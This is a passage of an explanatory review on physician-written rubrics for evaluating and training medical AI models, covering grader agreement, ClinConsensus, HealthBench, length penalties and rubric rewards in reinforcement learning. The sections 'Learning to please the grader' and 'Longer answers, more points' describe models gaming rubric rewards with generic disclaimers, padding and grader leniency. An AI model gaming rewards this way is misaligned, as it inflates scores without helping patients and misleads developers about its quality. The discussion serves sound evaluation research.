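The same figures imply that when one physician decided an answer did not meet a criterion, a second physician agreed only about half the time. Kappa is roughly 0.37, because two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on 65% of cases. ClinAlign's physicians, who chose between two answers, had a kappa of about 0.40. Writing the criteria down makes a physician's reasons visible, but it doesn't seem to have made physicians more consistent here.

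Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the verdicts by source. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8%, and the individual case for the remaining 81.8%. Few physicians were generally strict or lenient, so replacing the unusually strict ones would do very little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points.

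The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between answers, since some answers plainly meet a criterion and others plainly don't. How often pairs of physicians split suggests that disagreement makes up around three-fifths of the total variation.

Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement that the analysis found. Other physicians had already classified 711 of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

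| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Suppose the woman with flu asks whether she can take two more paracetamol tablets but doesn't say when she took the last two. One physician may accept an answer that gives the four-hour interval, while another may insist that the model ask her when she took them. Physicians can more easily agree that the model should admit uncertainty when there is no firm medical answer.

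Still, this classification explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the effect may also come from the criteria themselves, since those about seeking context drew the most disagreement of any group (30.0%). A developer could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details to the test conversations, but real patients leave such details out, and a model has to learn how to respond when they do.

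These judgements all concern only 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. Criteria written for one conversation may be easier to apply. Two physicians independently graded answers against such criteria for JHealthBench-L, a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations. Hisada and colleagues report that the physicians agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement was slightly lower than for the general criteria, but kappa was higher because "met" and "not met" were about equally common.

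### ClinConsensus

ClinConsensus is a larger test of specific criteria. Zheng and colleagues had 141 physicians prepare 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria recur across many cases, but about 42% appear in only one, such as those that require a particular dose or laboratory threshold. Two separate groups of physicians graded 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on those by DeepSeek V3.2.

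That average is better than the 0.68 estimated for HealthBench's general criteria. The comparison is rough, because each group in the Chinese study used checkers as well as graders, which may have removed careless mistakes. Graders often disagreed about answers that were broadly sensible but only implied an emergency threshold, a drug restriction or a follow-up plan. A strict grader would mark those items as missing, while a generous one would count them as implied.

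Zheng and colleagues also had physicians from leading hospitals answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% across the full set of cases, even though its grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physicians who graded models' answers. Physicians evidently ask for much more in a list of criteria than they include in an answer. The answers may have left out some things a busy doctor should have mentioned and others that no patient needs to read.

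The physicians' result became the passing mark for a second score. An answer that meets $s$ of the 30 criteria receives

$$\frac{\max(0,\;s-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets nine of the 30 criteria scores nothing, while meeting ten scores 5%, 20 scores 52% and all 30 scores 100%. This scale is meant to stop models from getting credit for a few correct remarks, and GPT-5.2's score falls to 32.9% on it. But the criteria all have equal weight. An answer that met 29 of them and left out only the instruction to call an ambulance would score 95%, so a dangerous omission lowers the score even less than it does on HealthBench. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

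Criteria this detailed take a long time to prepare. A physician needed about 8 hours to prepare an easy case for ClinConsensus and 16 for a hard one, or roughly 30,000 hours for the whole set before review. At their pace, ClinAlign's physicians could cover more than 300,000 questions in the same time. This comparison somewhat overstates the time that rubrics take, because the ClinConsensus hours include writing the cases.

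### From a score to a reward

A developer can train on a rubric by using its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, as ClinAlign did with GRPO. The developer then doesn't need a reward model to infer what the physicians valued from preference labels.

Suppose a model responds to the haemophilia question with the four answers in the earlier table. Their scores average 37%, or 57% without the penalty for failing to call for help. The differences from the average determine what training reinforces:

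| Answer | Difference from average, with the penalty | Difference from average, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help only | +3 | −17 |
| Fluids and dose, no call for help | −17 | +3 |
| Fluids only | −49 | −29 |
| All three | +63 | +43 |

Training pushes hardest towards the complete answer in both columns. It makes the second answer less likely with the penalty and slightly more likely without it. If the group had no complete answer, the answer that calls for help would score highest in the first column, and the answer that gives treatment without calling for help would score highest in the second.

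A rubric keeps graders from rewarding polish only if they interpret each criterion correctly. If the second haemophilia answer ended with "get help if the patient gets worse", a lenient grader might decide that this directs the user to call for help, and so cancel the penalty. That would raise the score from 20% to 60%. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases on HealthBench's emergency referral criteria, so such doubts can affect the most important criteria.

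It is harder to say how much better rubric rewards are than preference tuning. In ProMedical, GRPO did better than DPO, but both used the same reward signal, so the result doesn't show that written criteria are better than choices between answers. ALFA's slight gain from treating six qualities separately doesn't show it either, because language models wrote the pairs. To measure the value of physicians' criteria, a team would need to give two groups of physicians the same questions and the same number of paid hours. One group would write criteria, the other would choose between answers, and the team would train a copy of the same model on each group's work.

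### Criteria without evidence behind them

A precise criterion can still be wrong. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without a stated rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. If a criterion awards 8 points for one treatment and 3 for another, a developer can't check whether the difference reflects trial results or one physician's habits. *GAPS* proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This would make each medical claim easier to trace, but guidelines cover less about how to comfort a frightened patient or what to ask someone who has left out important details.

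Correct criteria may also apply in only one country. Hisada and colleagues graded the same kinds of answers against HealthBench criteria merely translated into Japanese and against versions adapted to Japanese practice. Adapting a criterion changed the verdict 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work. In one example, replacing the name of a cough syrup with a Japanese brand would have penalised a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients.

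The ranking of 18 models hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at overall scores could miss the problem. It would matter more in training, where the model would learn from each incorrect judgment. But local physicians can correct the criteria without starting over. Specialists working on the Japanese version accepted a language model's proposals for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% themselves.

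### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning encourages whatever raises the score, including things the physicians did not intend. Hisada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated. An answer could give the right interval between doses of paracetamol, meet every other criterion and add a dangerous remark about alcohol. If no criterion covers alcohol, the remark does not lower the score, and training may reinforce it along with the rest of the answer.

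Generic criteria are easier for models to meet than criteria specific to a case. On ClinConsensus, models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the case. During training, a model could learn to add "consult your doctor" to every answer before it learned to recommend the right dose.

Zheng and colleagues partly address this concern. In the half of cases where an answer could reach the passing mark of ten criteria without meeting any criterion specific to the case, only about 1% of passing answers did so. This is reassuring about the 11 models they tested, but those were finished models. Training a model for weeks against the same rubrics would reward answers that pass this way, and could make them much more common.

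A more accurate grader makes some shortcuts harder for the model being trained. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to grade answers using 52,209 verdicts by physicians. On answers from models not represented in its training data, its macro-F1 against the two groups of physicians averaged 0.826, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. A developer could use one grader for training and another for testing, so that a model that had only learned to exploit the first grader's weaknesses would do worse on the second. But neither grader would penalize a danger missing from the rubric, so physicians would still need to read some of the answers without using the rubric.

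Counting mistakes separately also helps, because large enough gains can hide them in a single total. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, tested 19 models on 5,620 real consultations from a Chinese online hospital, all with images patients had uploaded. Some of the best models met at least as many positive criteria as the treating physicians, but they also made more of the mistakes listed in the negative criteria and scored lower overall. The physicians may have had some advantage, because a language model drafted each rubric with access to the physician's reply. Other physicians then revised the rubrics to remove criteria that fitted that reply too closely.

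### Longer answers, more points

Longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's positive criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that HealthBench can reward length and that a developer could use this to raise a model's score without making it more useful or safer. The physicians' own answers on ClinConsensus show how much more a rubric can require than a doctor would normally write. Clinicians who choose between answers also tend to pick the longer one, so a model trained on rubrics instead of their choices may still learn to write too much, though for a different reason.

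OpenAI's remedy is to adjust scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers it by 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters on HealthBench Professional, which lowered its score by about 5.4 points. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.5 points before the adjustment and trails by 1.8 points after it.

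A length penalty on the test affects what a model learns only if the developer also applies it to the reward. Zhou and colleagues put length limits in the rubrics because the hospital's website already restricts the length of a physician's message. Either method could make a model omit something the patient needs. That risk is smaller if the criteria for essential advice are worth far more points than the model could gain by leaving the advice out.

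### Training and testing on similar rubrics

According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the company uses HealthBench and other tests with physician-written rubrics to measure its models' progress. If a developer also trains on such rubrics, a higher score may partly mean that the model has learned what rubric writers like to see. It could learn to mention warning signs, alternatives and follow-up in every answer, and earn points for each whether or not the patient benefited.

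In ClinAlign, training on GPT-5.1's uncorrected rubrics raised the small model's HealthBench score but not its medical reasoning score on another test. Both scores rose when physicians had corrected the rubrics, so the problem may come more from the lack of physician review than from the use of rubrics.

In response to a related worry, OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other held-out tests much better than gains on the older versions of HealthBench have. This is useful evidence that the newer test measures something general. But OpenAI doesn't describe those other tests, and if they also rely on physicians' rubrics, a model could do well on all of them for the same reason.

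A test with a different kind of evidence would be more convincing. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which a model works through 100 cases inside a simulated health record. A program checks whether the record ends up in the right state, and a rubric covers the reasoning and documentation. The model succeeds on a case only if it passes every checkpoint, so a well-written note can't make up for a missing order.
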